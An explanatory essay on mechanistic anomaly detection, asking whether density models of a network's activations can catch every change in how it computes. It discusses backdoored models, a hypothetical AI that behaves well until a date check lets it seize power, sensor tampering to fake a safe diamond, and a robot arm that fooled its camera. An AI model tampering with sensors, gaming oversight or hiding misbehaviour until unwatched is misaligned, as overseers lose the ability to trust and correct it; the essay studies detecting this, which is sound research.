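# Can a density model of a neural network's activations catch every change in its mechanism?

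## Mechanisms, activations and the claim to be tested

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of recognising when a neural network has reached an output by a different route than usual. A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and produces a new list for the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations, or hidden states, and anyone who runs the network on their own machine can record them.

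That suggests a simple alarm. It would fit a density model, which is a statistical model of which activations are usual, to activations from inputs on which the network behaves well. It would then flag any later input whose activations the model assigns low probability. This requires no understanding of what the network is doing, and it would be very general if it worked, because a network that computes its output in a new way would seem bound to produce different activations in the process. The question is whether a good enough density model, fitted to all the hidden states, would catch every such change.

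### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, set out the problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). In his example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a machine-learning model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. When the model predicts that they will show an undisturbed diamond, it usually does so because the diamond will still be there. But a robber might swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, or tamper with the cameras, and a model good enough to predict this would also predict the same picture.

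The prediction is identical in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The cases differ in why the model makes that prediction. In the ordinary case, the image stays constant because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, and something in the model's calculation corresponds to that fact. In the robbery, it stays constant because the robber noted how the diamond looked and built a copy.

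Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, explained in an interview with Daniel Filan (2023) that the diamond represents human beings who are alive and well. An AI system that chooses actions by their predicted effect on sensors could do as well by corrupting the sensors as by protecting the people. Xu hoped that the same method would expose a system that behaves well in training only because it could not get away with behaving badly. In both cases the harmful behaviour may look fine from outside, but the system would be selecting its actions by a mechanism that was not at work before.

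### The task

Erik Jenner and his collaborators describe the task using three components: a function $f$, in practice a neural network; a trusted set of inputs on which $f$ is assumed to behave normally; and untrusted inputs, some normal and some anomalous, which the detector has to sort. The detector's designer may have some of the untrusted inputs during training, but not their labels. With labels, the problem would reduce to ordinary supervised classification. The designer also can't wait to collect labelled examples, because even a single successful robbery may be unacceptable.

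The trusted set is the collection of inputs that defines what is normal, so a mechanistic anomaly is always relative to that set. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes the defender's task as deciding whether an output arises from mechanisms consistent with the trusted set or from mechanisms absent from it.

This differs from the older kind of anomaly detection, which Xu illustrates with a widget production line. The manufacturer measures each widget and discards any that lies several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Christiano contrasts such intrinsic outliers, which look odd in themselves, with inputs that $f$ handles unusually. A network may process an ordinary input abnormally. It may also use its usual mechanism on a harmless input that is unlike the trusted set. This second case is called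 benign novelty, and an ideal detector would let the input pass.

A "mechanism" here means the route by which a network gets from an input to an output. The term has no agreed formal definition, and Jenner and his collaborators suggest that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. Clear examples are still easy to find. In one from Christiano, a language model writes stories in which a character screams. The model represents the character as scared in one story and excited in another, so a different mechanism produces the scream in each.

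In other cases, whether the mechanism has changed depends on how finely one describes the computation. Filan gave the example of an AI system that checks the date every day, behaves well if fewer than fifty days have passed, and otherwise tries to seize power. In a coarse description, the system follows the same procedure on day 3 and day 50. Xu would still count day 50 as a new mechanism, because explaining why the system behaved well in training requires mentioning that the check always gave the same answer. He conceded that this rule also covers harmless changes, such as a system reading the year as 2024 for the first time, because something that had always been constant has taken a new value.

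Xu's answer relies on an explanation, which here means an account of which internal steps produce a behaviour on the trusted set. People need not be able to understand this account. Christiano and Xu aim to find such explanations and test whether they still hold on a new input. A density model uses only the activations, without an explanation of the behaviour.

For experiments, researchers need networks in which they know when the mechanism has changed. They most often use a backdoor, a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Keenan and colleagues explain that researchers rely on backdoors because they cannot readily obtain models that reason deceptively on their own. A backdoor gives them two mechanisms in one network and a label for each input showing which mechanism is active.

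### Fitting a density model to activations

Modern language models pass activations from layer to layer in a long vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. In Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries, and the model computes one vector at each of its 32 layers for every token (a word or piece of a word). One token yields about 131,000 numbers, and a thousand-token document about 131 million. The trace of an input is the full set of these numbers, over all layers and positions. Individual entries seldom mean much on their own. Networks often represent a feature, a property of the input such as its language or tone, as a direction in the vector space, so the feature's strength affects many entries at once.

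The simplest density model is a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve in many dimensions. Fitting one takes three steps. The researcher runs the network on the trusted set and records the activations at some layer, then computes their mean $\mu$, and then computes their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the spread of each activation and the correlation between each pair. For a new activation vector $x$, the score is the Mahalanobis distance:

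$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

$D(x)$ is the distance from the mean, scaled by the spread in each direction. The log-density of a Gaussian equals a constant minus $\tfrac{1}{2}D(x)^2$, so ranking inputs by distance is the same as ranking them by improbability.

Because the distance is divided by the covariance, a Gaussian can detect an unusual combination of individually ordinary values, provided the change shows up in correlations between pairs. Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The point (1, 1) is then at a distance of about 1, while the point (1, −1) is at a distance of about 14.

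When the trusted set holds fewer examples than there are activations, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The baseline in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) avoids this by adding a small constant to every variance before inverting. The distance of a new input also has to be compared with the distances of trusted inputs, because even ordinary inputs lie far from the mean. In $d$ dimensions, a typical draw from the Gaussian lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean, or 64 for 4,096 activations.

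Most detectors read only part of the trace. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that covers more. It takes the change in the hidden state from each layer to the next, computes a Mahalanobis distance for each change (ignoring correlations), and combines the distances into one score. The reason for covering every layer is that signs of backdoors appeared in the middle layers of Llama 3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma 2. Even this detector reads only the last token of the prompt, so "all hidden states" remains an idealisation.

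Richer models don't assume that activations follow a bell curve. A normalising flow learns a reversible transformation that turns activations into a simple known distribution, from which one can compute the probability of any new activation. An autoencoder learns to compress activations and rebuild them. A large rebuilding error marks an input as unusual, but the error is only a substitute for a probability. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, the technology behind image generators, on one billion residual-stream activations. They wanted better tools for steering and interpreting language models, not for detecting unusual activations, but their models' fit improved smoothly with computing power, so one can at least approach a "good enough" density model.

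Jenner considers density methods arguably rather unprincipled because they treat activations as meaningless vectors and ignore the network's computational structure, meaning how each layer's activations are computed from those of earlier layers. He still expects them to be strong baselines, the simple methods that a more sophisticated one has to beat. He and his collaborators think the available baselines are likely much stronger than current interpretability techniques.

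Early results supported him. The research group EleutherAI built detectors that estimate how much each internal component affects the output, which is closer to examining the mechanism than looking at activations alone. In its *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, none of these detectors consistently beat baselines that used only activations. A more flexible density model did not help much either. In the group's *MAD Research Update 2*, a normalising flow performed almost exactly as well as plain Mahalanobis distance.

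### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

A detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds a chosen threshold. An anomaly that scores below the threshold is a miss, and a normal case that scores above it is a false alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that 1 percent of safe conversations, drawn from the same source as the training data, exceeded it. They tested seven kinds of misbehaviour that the training data left out, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lies about failed function calls. A classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe conversations caught 38.8 percent on average, and adding a Mahalanobis score raised that to 44.8 percent. The detectors were meant to catch harmful conversations, whatever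 mechanism produced them, so these figures do not directly measure mechanistic anomaly detection. The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the inputs used to measure it, since the same combined detector flagged 98.4 percent of harmless conversations in Swahili.

Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. *Are Anomaly Scores Telling the Whole Story?* (Cao, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of all possible pairs of one anomaly and one normal case in which the anomaly scores higher. If three anomalies score 9, 5 and 2 and three normal cases score 4, 3 and 1, the anomaly scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

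AUROC is an average, so a high AUROC doesn't show that a detector catches every anomaly. For example, a detector might score 99 percent of anomalies above all normal inputs and the remaining 1 percent below all of them. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but it could catch that 1 percent only by flagging every normal input too. This matters if an adversary can choose which kind of anomaly to produce, because the adversary could choose one from that 1 percent.

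### Three strengths of the claim

The idea that a density model would catch every changed mechanism bundles together three claims of increasing strength:

1. A changed mechanism always changes the activations.
2. The changed activations are always improbable under a good density model.
3. A threshold on the model's score then catches every anomaly at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

Strength 1 concerns only the network and involves no statistics. Strength 2 also depends on the trusted set, because activations can differ from what the usual mechanism would have produced and still fall well within the range that trusted inputs cover. It fails if tampering can combine familiar features in a new way without the result looking rare. Strength 3 adds a requirement about everything that is not an anomaly, and it becomes doubtful if harmless new inputs look just as unusual as anomalies while the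 network processes them as usual.

Most published statements of the idea are weaker than strength 3. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) come nearest to strength 2 in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, where they hypothesise that anomalous examples produce network behaviours that are statistical outliers relative to normal ones. They conclude that no detector they tried works across all models and tasks. The talk *Heuristic Arguments*, hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents the intuition that activations should differ systematically between an AI that is trying to do its task and one that is trying to deceive its overseers. In the research agenda *MAD Agenda*, Westover hopes that activations "look really weird" when a model does something extreme, and lists the false-alarm rate among the worries. Keenan and colleagues built a detector that avoids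 analysing activations, so that it could complement the methods that do. They say those methods all assume that anomalous mechanisms leave detectable patterns in activations.

Xu is even less enthusiastic. He told Filan that people might get somewhere by looking at a model and noticing that its neurons "are distributed weirdly now", but that he was largely not aiming for this.

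## Deduction: what fixed weights guarantee, and what a density score adds

### The argument from fixed weights

Strength 1, that a changed mechanism always changes the activations, follows from how a network computes. Write $h_0$ for the vectors that stand for an input's tokens before the first layer, and $h_1, \dots, h_L$ for the activations after each of the $L$ layers, taking all positions together. The trace of an input $x$ is then

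$$T(x) = (h_0, h_1, \dots, h_L), \qquad h_{l+1} = g_l(h_l).$$

Here $g_l$ is the function that a layer computes with its learned weights. Once training ends the weights stay put, so each $g_l$ is the same function for every input. The argument takes four steps:

1. Two runs of the network use the same weights, so they can differ only in the numbers that pass through it.
2. The trace contains those numbers at every layer. Anything that happens inside a layer follows from the numbers entering it and from the layer's weights.
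3. The mechanism at work on an input is a fact about this computation. The trace therefore determines the mechanism: there is some function $m$ such that the mechanism for $x$ is $m(T(x))$.
4. Two inputs with the same trace would have the same mechanism, so two inputs with different mechanisms must have different traces.

Step 3 is the most open to question because nobody has a formal definition of a mechanism. Christiano, writing for the Alignment Research Center, argues that the weights "screen off" the training process, so it should be possible to explain any behaviour from the weights and the inputs alone. This would answer the objection that the reason for an output lies partly in the network's training. Fixed weights also determine the response to every input, so they cover a definition that refers to what the network would have done on a slightly different input.

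The argument holds only if the weights are fixed. Suppose a unit adds two activations that both equal 1 on some input, so it outputs 2. Someone then edits the weights so that the unit doubles the first activation and ignores the second. The unit still outputs 2 on that input and the trace is identical, but the route has changed. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a detector fitted to a network before someone tampers with its weights. For the guarantee to apply to a backdoor, the designer has to record the trusted activations from the network that already contains it.

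With that condition, the proof of strength 1 is complete. But it is little help in building a detector, because inputs that share a mechanism also have different traces. For example, adding a comma to a prompt changes its trace, since the vectors in $h_0$ encode the tokens. The four steps show that a correct detector exists, namely $m$ itself, and that someone with enough labelled examples might learn to approximate it. A density score is also a function of the trace, but nothing in the argument connects it to $m$.

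### Probability zero and high density

A defender of strength 2 might argue from probability. If the anomalous mechanism never occurs on the trusted distribution (the probability distribution that trusted inputs come from), then the traces that go with this mechanism have a total probability of zero. It seems to follow that they are as improbable as possible, and that a good density model must flag them.

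This step confuses probability with density. Density measures how tightly probability is packed around a point, and it can be high at a point that has probability zero. Under a standard normal distribution, every exact value has probability zero, including 0, where the density is highest.

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so it has finitely many possible prompts and traces. The traces are isolated points in a space with about 131,000 dimensions per token for Llama 3 8B, and a finite set of points has no volume. Points from two mechanisms can lie among each other. The inference from zero probability to zero density is therefore unsound. It would be sound if the anomalous traces filled a region with volume, because zero probability would then force the density to be zero almost everywhere in that region.

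For example, suppose the trace is a single whole number. Trusted inputs always produce even numbers, mostly near 0, and a second mechanism always produces odd ones. Odd numbers therefore have probability zero under the trusted distribution. But a bell curve fitted to the even numbers gives 1 a higher density than 50, so a detector based on it would flag 50, the normal value, before 1.

The bell curve is a bad model here. An exact model would list the probability of each number and give every odd number zero. But it would also give zero to every harmless number missing from the trusted distribution, and so rank those numbers the same as the anomalies. No one can learn from a finite sample which traces have a probability of exactly zero. Christiano points out that sensor tampering may have some probability on the training distribution even if the training set contains no example of it.

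### What a perfect model of the trace would measure

If a good enough density model can catch every change in mechanism, then an exact one can, so the following derivation is for the exact model. It is the author's own reasoning, not a published result.

Let $P(s)$ be the probability of a prompt $s$ on the trusted distribution, and assume that no two prompts have the same trace. The network then produces the trace $T(s)$ when the prompt is $s$ and on no other occasion, so

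$$P(\text{trace} = T(s)) = P(s).$$

A perfect model of traces therefore gives each input exactly the score that a perfect model of prompts would give it. Splitting the probability layer by layer shows where the processing went:

$$P(h_0, h_1, \dots, h_L) = P(h_0)\,P(h_1 \mid h_0)\,P(h_2 \mid h_1)\cdots P(h_L \mid h_{L-1}).$$

The fixed weights determine $h_1$ from $h_0$, $h_2$ from $h_1$, and so on. Every factor after the first therefore equals 1, on normal and anomalous inputs alike, which leaves $P(h_0)$, the probability of the text. Abnormal processing could affect the score only through those later factors, so it has no effect on the score.

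So the ranking doesn't depend on the network, as long as the network gives every prompt its own trace. Perfect trace models for a clean network, a copy with a backdoor, and an untrained network with random weights would all rank prompts in the same order. If the backdoor's trigger is a rare string, the perfect model will flag a prompt that contains it, but it will also flag that prompt on the clean network, where the string does nothing. If the trigger is a common phrase, the model won't flag the prompt.

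The ranking is also a poor guide to anything suspicious. Suppose each token of ordinary text carries about 3 bits. A typical 10-token prompt then has a probability of about $2^{-30}$, and a typical 1,000-token prompt about $2^{-3000}$, so nearly every long prompt ranks as more anomalous than nearly every short one. Dividing by length would remove this effect, but the score would still measure a property of the text.

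In the limit, then, strength 2 becomes the claim that every input that triggers a new mechanism is improbable as an input. That may hold for some attacks, but it depends on where the inputs come from and what an adversary chooses to send, not on hidden states.

### Does every prompt have its own trace?

For the complete trace, the assumption is nearly trivial, because $h_0$ already identifies the tokens unless two of them share a vector. But most detectors use much less than the complete trace, often only the last token's activations at one layer. One might hope that different prompts produce the same activations there, so that the score depends on the processing and not the wording.

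*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in a standard language model, different prompts have different last-token states at the final layer with probability one. The proof treats the distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The proof rules out the first possibility by giving one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. Randomly drawn starting weights therefore have probability zero of landing in the set where the distance is zero. Gradient descent doesn't change this, because a training step can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set without volume.

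The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a finite prompt length, smooth components and a finite number of training steps. Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from four collections of text and code, compared about 5 billion pairs, and found no two prompts with the same last-token state at any layer. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. Their algorithm also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small at all positions in one layer.

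Collisions can occur by design, for instance if someone gives two tokens identical vectors, or through coarse rounding. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) checked Llama 3 and Qwen models layer by layer. It found no collisions in full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. These exceptions are too few to suggest that hidden states generally lose the information that identifies the prompt. The limiting case therefore covers a detector that reads one token at one layer as well as one that reads everything.

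Different states can still be extremely close. In Llama 3.1 8B, Nikolaou and colleagues measured a smallest distance of 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. Von Strauss found that as prompts get longer, the pairs that are hardest to separate move closer together relative to the number of tokens in which they differ. Any practical density model will fail to separate many of these pairs, although an exact one separates them all.

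### Density depends on the coordinates

Practical models also differ from the exact one in treating activations as points in a continuous space, so they assign densities instead of probabilities. A density depends on how the data are represented, and Le Lan and Dinh (2020) base their argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* on this fact. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, the result for a case should not change when the case is re-described without losing information. Density scoring violates this principle, whereas classification satisfies it, since a photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog after conversion to another file format.

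If $f$ is an invertible map from old coordinates to new ones, the density changes according to

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{\left|\det J_f(x)\right|},$$

where $J_f(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $x$ and its determinant measures how much $f$ stretches space there. Density falls where the map spreads points apart and rises where it crowds them together.

The simplest example has one dimension. Let $X$ be a standard normal variable. Its density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.000134 at 4, so a density score ranks 4 as about 3,000 times less likely than 0. Now pass $X$ through its own cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, which turns each value into the probability of drawing something smaller. The value 0 becomes 0.5, and 4 becomes 0.99997. Nothing is lost, because $\Phi$ has an inverse. But the derivative of $\Phi$ at $x$ is the normal density $\varphi(x)$ itself,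 so the new density is

$$\frac{\varphi(x)}{\varphi(x)} = 1$$

at every point. The values 0 and 4 now tie, and so does everything else. The map has squeezed the tails: it shrinks a short interval around 4 by a factor of about 7,470 and one around 0 by a factor of only 2.5, which exactly cancels the original difference.

Le Lan and Dinh show that the same thing can happen in any number of dimensions, and that the result can be worse than a tie. For almost any ranking of points, there is an invertible change of coordinates, altering only one coordinate, after which a perfect density model produces that ranking. Knowing the overall shape of the distribution does not help, because in two or more dimensions one can swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly without changing the overall distribution, by twisting a small region that contains both.

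A common fix is to test for typicality. In high dimensions, nearly all draws from a Gaussian lie far from its centre, so this test flags inputs whose density is unusually high as well as unusually low. It also fails in the uniform coordinates, because every point there has the average density and passes.

An invertible linear change of coordinates, such as a rotation, stretches space by the same factor everywhere, so it doesn't change the ranking. Mahalanobis distance doesn't even change in value if it is refitted in the new coordinates. Uneven stretching can change the ranking, and a neural network stretches space unevenly at every layer because its nonlinear steps compress some ranges of values and expand others. An input can therefore rank differently at two layers that carry the same information about it, even with a perfect density model at each.

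Le Lan and Dinh agree that people rarely design features to mislead a detector, as these coordinates do, but they worry that features often come from processes nobody fully understands. Hidden states fit this description well. Training shaped them to help the network predict its targets, not to put abnormal processing in regions of low density.

A density of zero remains zero in any coordinates, so a perfect model would catch every anomaly if anomalies lay strictly outside the region that normal data can reach. Le Lan and Dinh report that other researchers working at the same time assumed anomalies do lie outside it, and concluded that real detectors fail because of imperfect estimation. Le Lan and Dinh doubt the assumption, because adding any amount of Gaussian noise to the data makes the density positive everywhere.

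One kind of score does survive a change of coordinates: the ratio of two densities. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a point $x$ is anomalous rises with

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{anomalous})}{p(x \mid \text{normal})},$$

and the stretching factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. But the numerator requires a model of what anomalies look like. Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to work without one.

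Le Lan and Dinh's trick doesn't apply directly to discrete data, because relabelling prompts doesn't change their probabilities. A defender of strength 2 can therefore use the exact probabilities of traces, which don't depend on coordinates but describe the text rather than how the network processes it. The defender can instead use densities in activation space, which can reflect this processing but depend on the coordinates that training happened to produce.

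### Experiments on likelihood

The experiments that first exposed the problem date from 2018 and 2020, and they used small images and generative models that newer kinds have since surpassed. They still matter because they directly tested the intuition behind density scoring. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalising flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed the likelihood of new CIFAR-10 photographs and of images from SVHN, a collection of pictures of house numbers. They reported the likelihoods in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image.

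The CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.464 bits per pixel value and the house numbers 2.389. An image has 3,072 pixel values, so the log-likelihood Glow assigned to a typical house number was about 3,300 bits higher than for a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits (1.833 bits per pixel value, against 2.958 for clothing). Two other kinds of generative model showed the same pattern, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference.

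The effect ran in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs the higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues traced this to the mean and variance of the pixel values. The house-number images (SVHN) have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as they put it. Making images greyer, which moves the pixel values towards the middle, raised their likelihood.

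In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) tested the objection that pixels are the wrong thing to model. They trained the same type of flow, RealNVP, first on raw pixels and then on 1,792 features that a separate image classifier had computed from the same pictures. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits.

| Training images | Foreign images | AUROC on pixels | AUROC on learned features |
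|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.06 is far worse than guessing, because the flow ranked nearly every house number as more normal than nearly every image of the kind it was trained on. Training on learned features instead of pixels fixed this almost completely, except in one case where the AUROC was 0.73. The flows trained on pixels had learned to predict each pixel from its neighbours, which works on almost any picture.

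This is the best evidence in the older literature for density models on hidden states. It is good evidence that these models can detect unfamiliar content, but not that they detect unfamiliar processing, because the classifier might process a house number the same way it processes its usual inputs.

Kirichenko and colleagues also explain why fitting the training data well is not enough. For any density model and any finite training set, there is another model that gives every training point the same density and gives any chosen set of points outside the training data a density as high as one likes. Maximum likelihood training doesn't distinguish between the two, so the result depends on the model's inductive bias, the kind of pattern its design makes easy to learn. The researchers trained a flow to give CIFAR-10 high likelihood and CelebA low likelihood. It learned to do this, but it still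 gave images of house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

More recent work tests the same idea on learned features and finds that a better density model can be a worse detector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, took features from ResNet-50, an image classifier trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. They fitted one Gaussian per category, the model behind a common version of Mahalanobis distance. They then deliberately made the model worse by replacing the measured covariance, step by step, with one that treats every direction alike. At each step, the likelihood of ordinary ImageNet features fell, but detection of photographs from outside the 1,000 categories improved.

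They also trained RealNVP flows of different sizes on CelebA. The flows that assigned the lowest likelihood to portraits detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but beyond a certain point AUROC fell as likelihood rose. EleutherAI's result on language models, where a flexible flow did no better than plain Mahalanobis distance, is consistent with this.

A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows why. Normal cases come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and anomalies come from one with mean 2 and variance 1. The perfect density model is centred at 0, so it flags points far from 0 in either direction, including −3, which is almost certainly normal. A model centred far to the left fits the data badly, but its density falls steadily from left to right across the data, so it gives larger values higher anomaly scores, which is the best possible rule here. The AUROC is 0.86 for the perfect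 model and 0.92 for the badly fitting one. Which rule is better depends on where the anomalies are, and that can't be learned from the normal data.

### Why imperfect models can still work

People who use these detectors could fairly object to most of this, because nobody fits an exact model of the trace. A Gaussian keeps only a mean and a covariance, and it may be useful because it smooths and simplifies.

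Suppose a unit outputs $\max(0, h-3)$, where $h$ is an activation from the layer before. If $h$ follows a standard normal distribution on the trusted set, it exceeds 3 about once in 740 inputs, so a small trusted set may contain no such input. A simple model fitted to that set will describe the unit's output as always close to 0. When a new input gives $h = 4$, the unit outputs 1, and the simple model assigns this a very low density. An exact layer-by-layer model would give this output a probability of 1 given $h = 4$, because the weights determine the output from $h$. The extra alarm comes entirely from the simple model's error, which is useful here because the unit is doing something it didn't do before.

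Li and colleagues make a similar point about content. Suppose a collection of pictures is half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that captures the frequency of each breed will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, which is useless to someone looking for pictures of other animals. A coarser model that has only two categories, dog and cat, would work much better. They conclude that detection needs a coarse description of the input that keeps the differences that matter and ideally nothing else.

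If this reply is right that a density model's value lies in what it leaves out, then a more accurate fit won't by itself produce a detector that catches everything. Somebody has to decide what to leave out, and the right choice depends on the anomaly. When Li and colleagues restricted Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best separated ImageNet from one particular outside dataset, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. They needed examples from the outside dataset to find those directions, and in one of their tests the directions chosen for one dataset made detection of two others worse.

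Recent detectors build in such choices explicitly. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) uses a density model to look for invented facts in a language model's hidden states. A small network first compresses each state, which might contain 4,096 numbers, and is meant to filter out syntax while keeping meaning. Training on pairs of factual and hallucinated states then pushes the hallucinated ones into regions of low density. This design is reasonable, but it needs labelled anomalies. *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space* (2026) reports problems with likelihood scores and instead requires normal sequences to follow a prescribed pattern of change over time. A statistical test then checks whether a new sequence fits that pattern, which can reveal anomalies even in regions of high density.

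Simplifying the trace also gives up the one guarantee that deduction provided, because the fixed-weights argument applies only to the complete trace. Once a detector compresses the trace, two inputs that the network handles by different mechanisms can have the same compressed description, and no density model fitted to that description can separate them. Li and colleagues produced near-collisions of this kind with a network trained to distinguish only aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features at the last layer before the output almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

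## Constructed cases: familiar features in new combinations

A network can produce its output through a new mechanism without any single activation taking an unusual value. Tampering might use only features that appear on the trusted set, but in combinations that normal inputs don't produce. This possibility casts doubt on strength 2, the claim that the changed activations are always improbable.

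The same difficulty appears in older research on anomaly detection. Cohen, Tzachor and Hoshen (2023), in *Set Features for Anomaly Detection*, point out that leading image detectors often score each patch of a picture separately and flag the picture if any patch looks abnormal. This works poorly when the anomaly is an unusual combination of normal elements, such as two left shoes in a shoebox, because no single patch looks abnormal.

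In a post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano proposes a test of this kind for neural networks, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern of live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Two sensors lie on a diagonal, and a network predicts their readings. In training, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed over both. In the anomaly, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. Both gliders are ordinary, and if boards often contain several gliders in random places, this pair is about as probable as any other particular pair. It differs from other pairs only in its effect on the sensors. Christiano expects that a classifier trained on labelled cases would solve the problem, but that solving it by mechanistic anomaly detection is harder.

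### Two sensors that misfire together

Xu gave a simpler case in his interview with Filan. A camera and a scale both check for the diamond, which is there half the time in training, so each sensor is on about half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would be on together a quarter of the time, but they are on together about half the time because the diamond switches on both. Each sensor also occasionally misfires by itself. Tampering makes both misfire at once when the diamond is gone.

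Xu used an example with five levers to show why an AI system might choose to tamper. A robber is coming, which never happened in training. Each lever costs $1 to flip. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, and the last two switch on one sensor each. A search for the cheapest way to get both sensors on will find the last two levers, which cost $2, before the wall, which costs $3.

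Xu said that the two misfires might coincide in only one in a thousand or one in a million training cases, so one could assume during training that they never coincide and lose almost nothing. On the tampered input, the same assumption fails completely. He would exploit this difference by dropping parts of an explanation. A former ARC researcher later criticised this idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*.

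How well a density model would do depends on what it reads. Suppose each sensor misfires independently on one input in 1,000. The possible situations then have these probabilities:

| Situation | Both sensors on? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, no misfire | Yes | 49.9% |
| Diamond absent, no misfire | No | 49.9% |
| Diamond present, one misfire | Yes | 0.1% |
| Diamond absent, one misfire | No | 0.1% |
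| Diamond present, both misfire | Yes | 1 in 2 million |
| Diamond absent, both misfire | Yes | 1 in 2 million |

A density model that covers only the two sensors will never flag tampering, because "both on" is the most common reading. A model that covers the diamond and the two misfires as separate features assigns tampering a probability of 1 in 2 million, and a threshold that catches it would cause only about one false alarm in 2 million inputs. The density approach therefore passes the test when it covers only these three features, but it runs into trouble when it also covers thousands of others.

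Filan objected that the two misfires might have a common cause, since the AI wanted the diamond to appear safe. Xu replied that an explanation has to include how the action worked, which was by manipulating one sensor and then the other. Filan's point is encouraging for a density model because, if the network has a separate feature for tampering, that feature would be inactive on trusted inputs and its activation would be unusual in its own right. In Christiano's version of the case, a robber tampers with both a camera and a pressure plate, so there is a common cause. The objection about combinations applies when the network represents the two misfires but nothing that links them.

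### Directions that matter and directions that don't

Eric Neyman, a theoretical researcher at ARC, raised two objections to looking for outliers among activations in his 2023 talk *Heuristic Arguments*. He began with a robot arm that OpenAI trained to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera at another angle would expose this, but Neyman argued that a sufficiently advanced AI could learn to exploit loopholes in better oversight too. He therefore asked whether a model that earns a high reward on a new input does so for the same reasons as on the trusted set.

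One objection is that naive outlier detection treats all directions in activation space as equally important, though some influence the model's behaviour much more than others. The other is that anomalousness may not be a linear function of the activations, though the method might work reasonably well if it is. Neyman instead proposes finding features that causally explain why the model does well on the trusted set, and looking for outliers among those features. Such a feature might be the product of three activations. If the features are enough to predict the high reward on the new input, the model is not behaving anomalously. ARC now hopes to detect such structure as the model acquires it during training.

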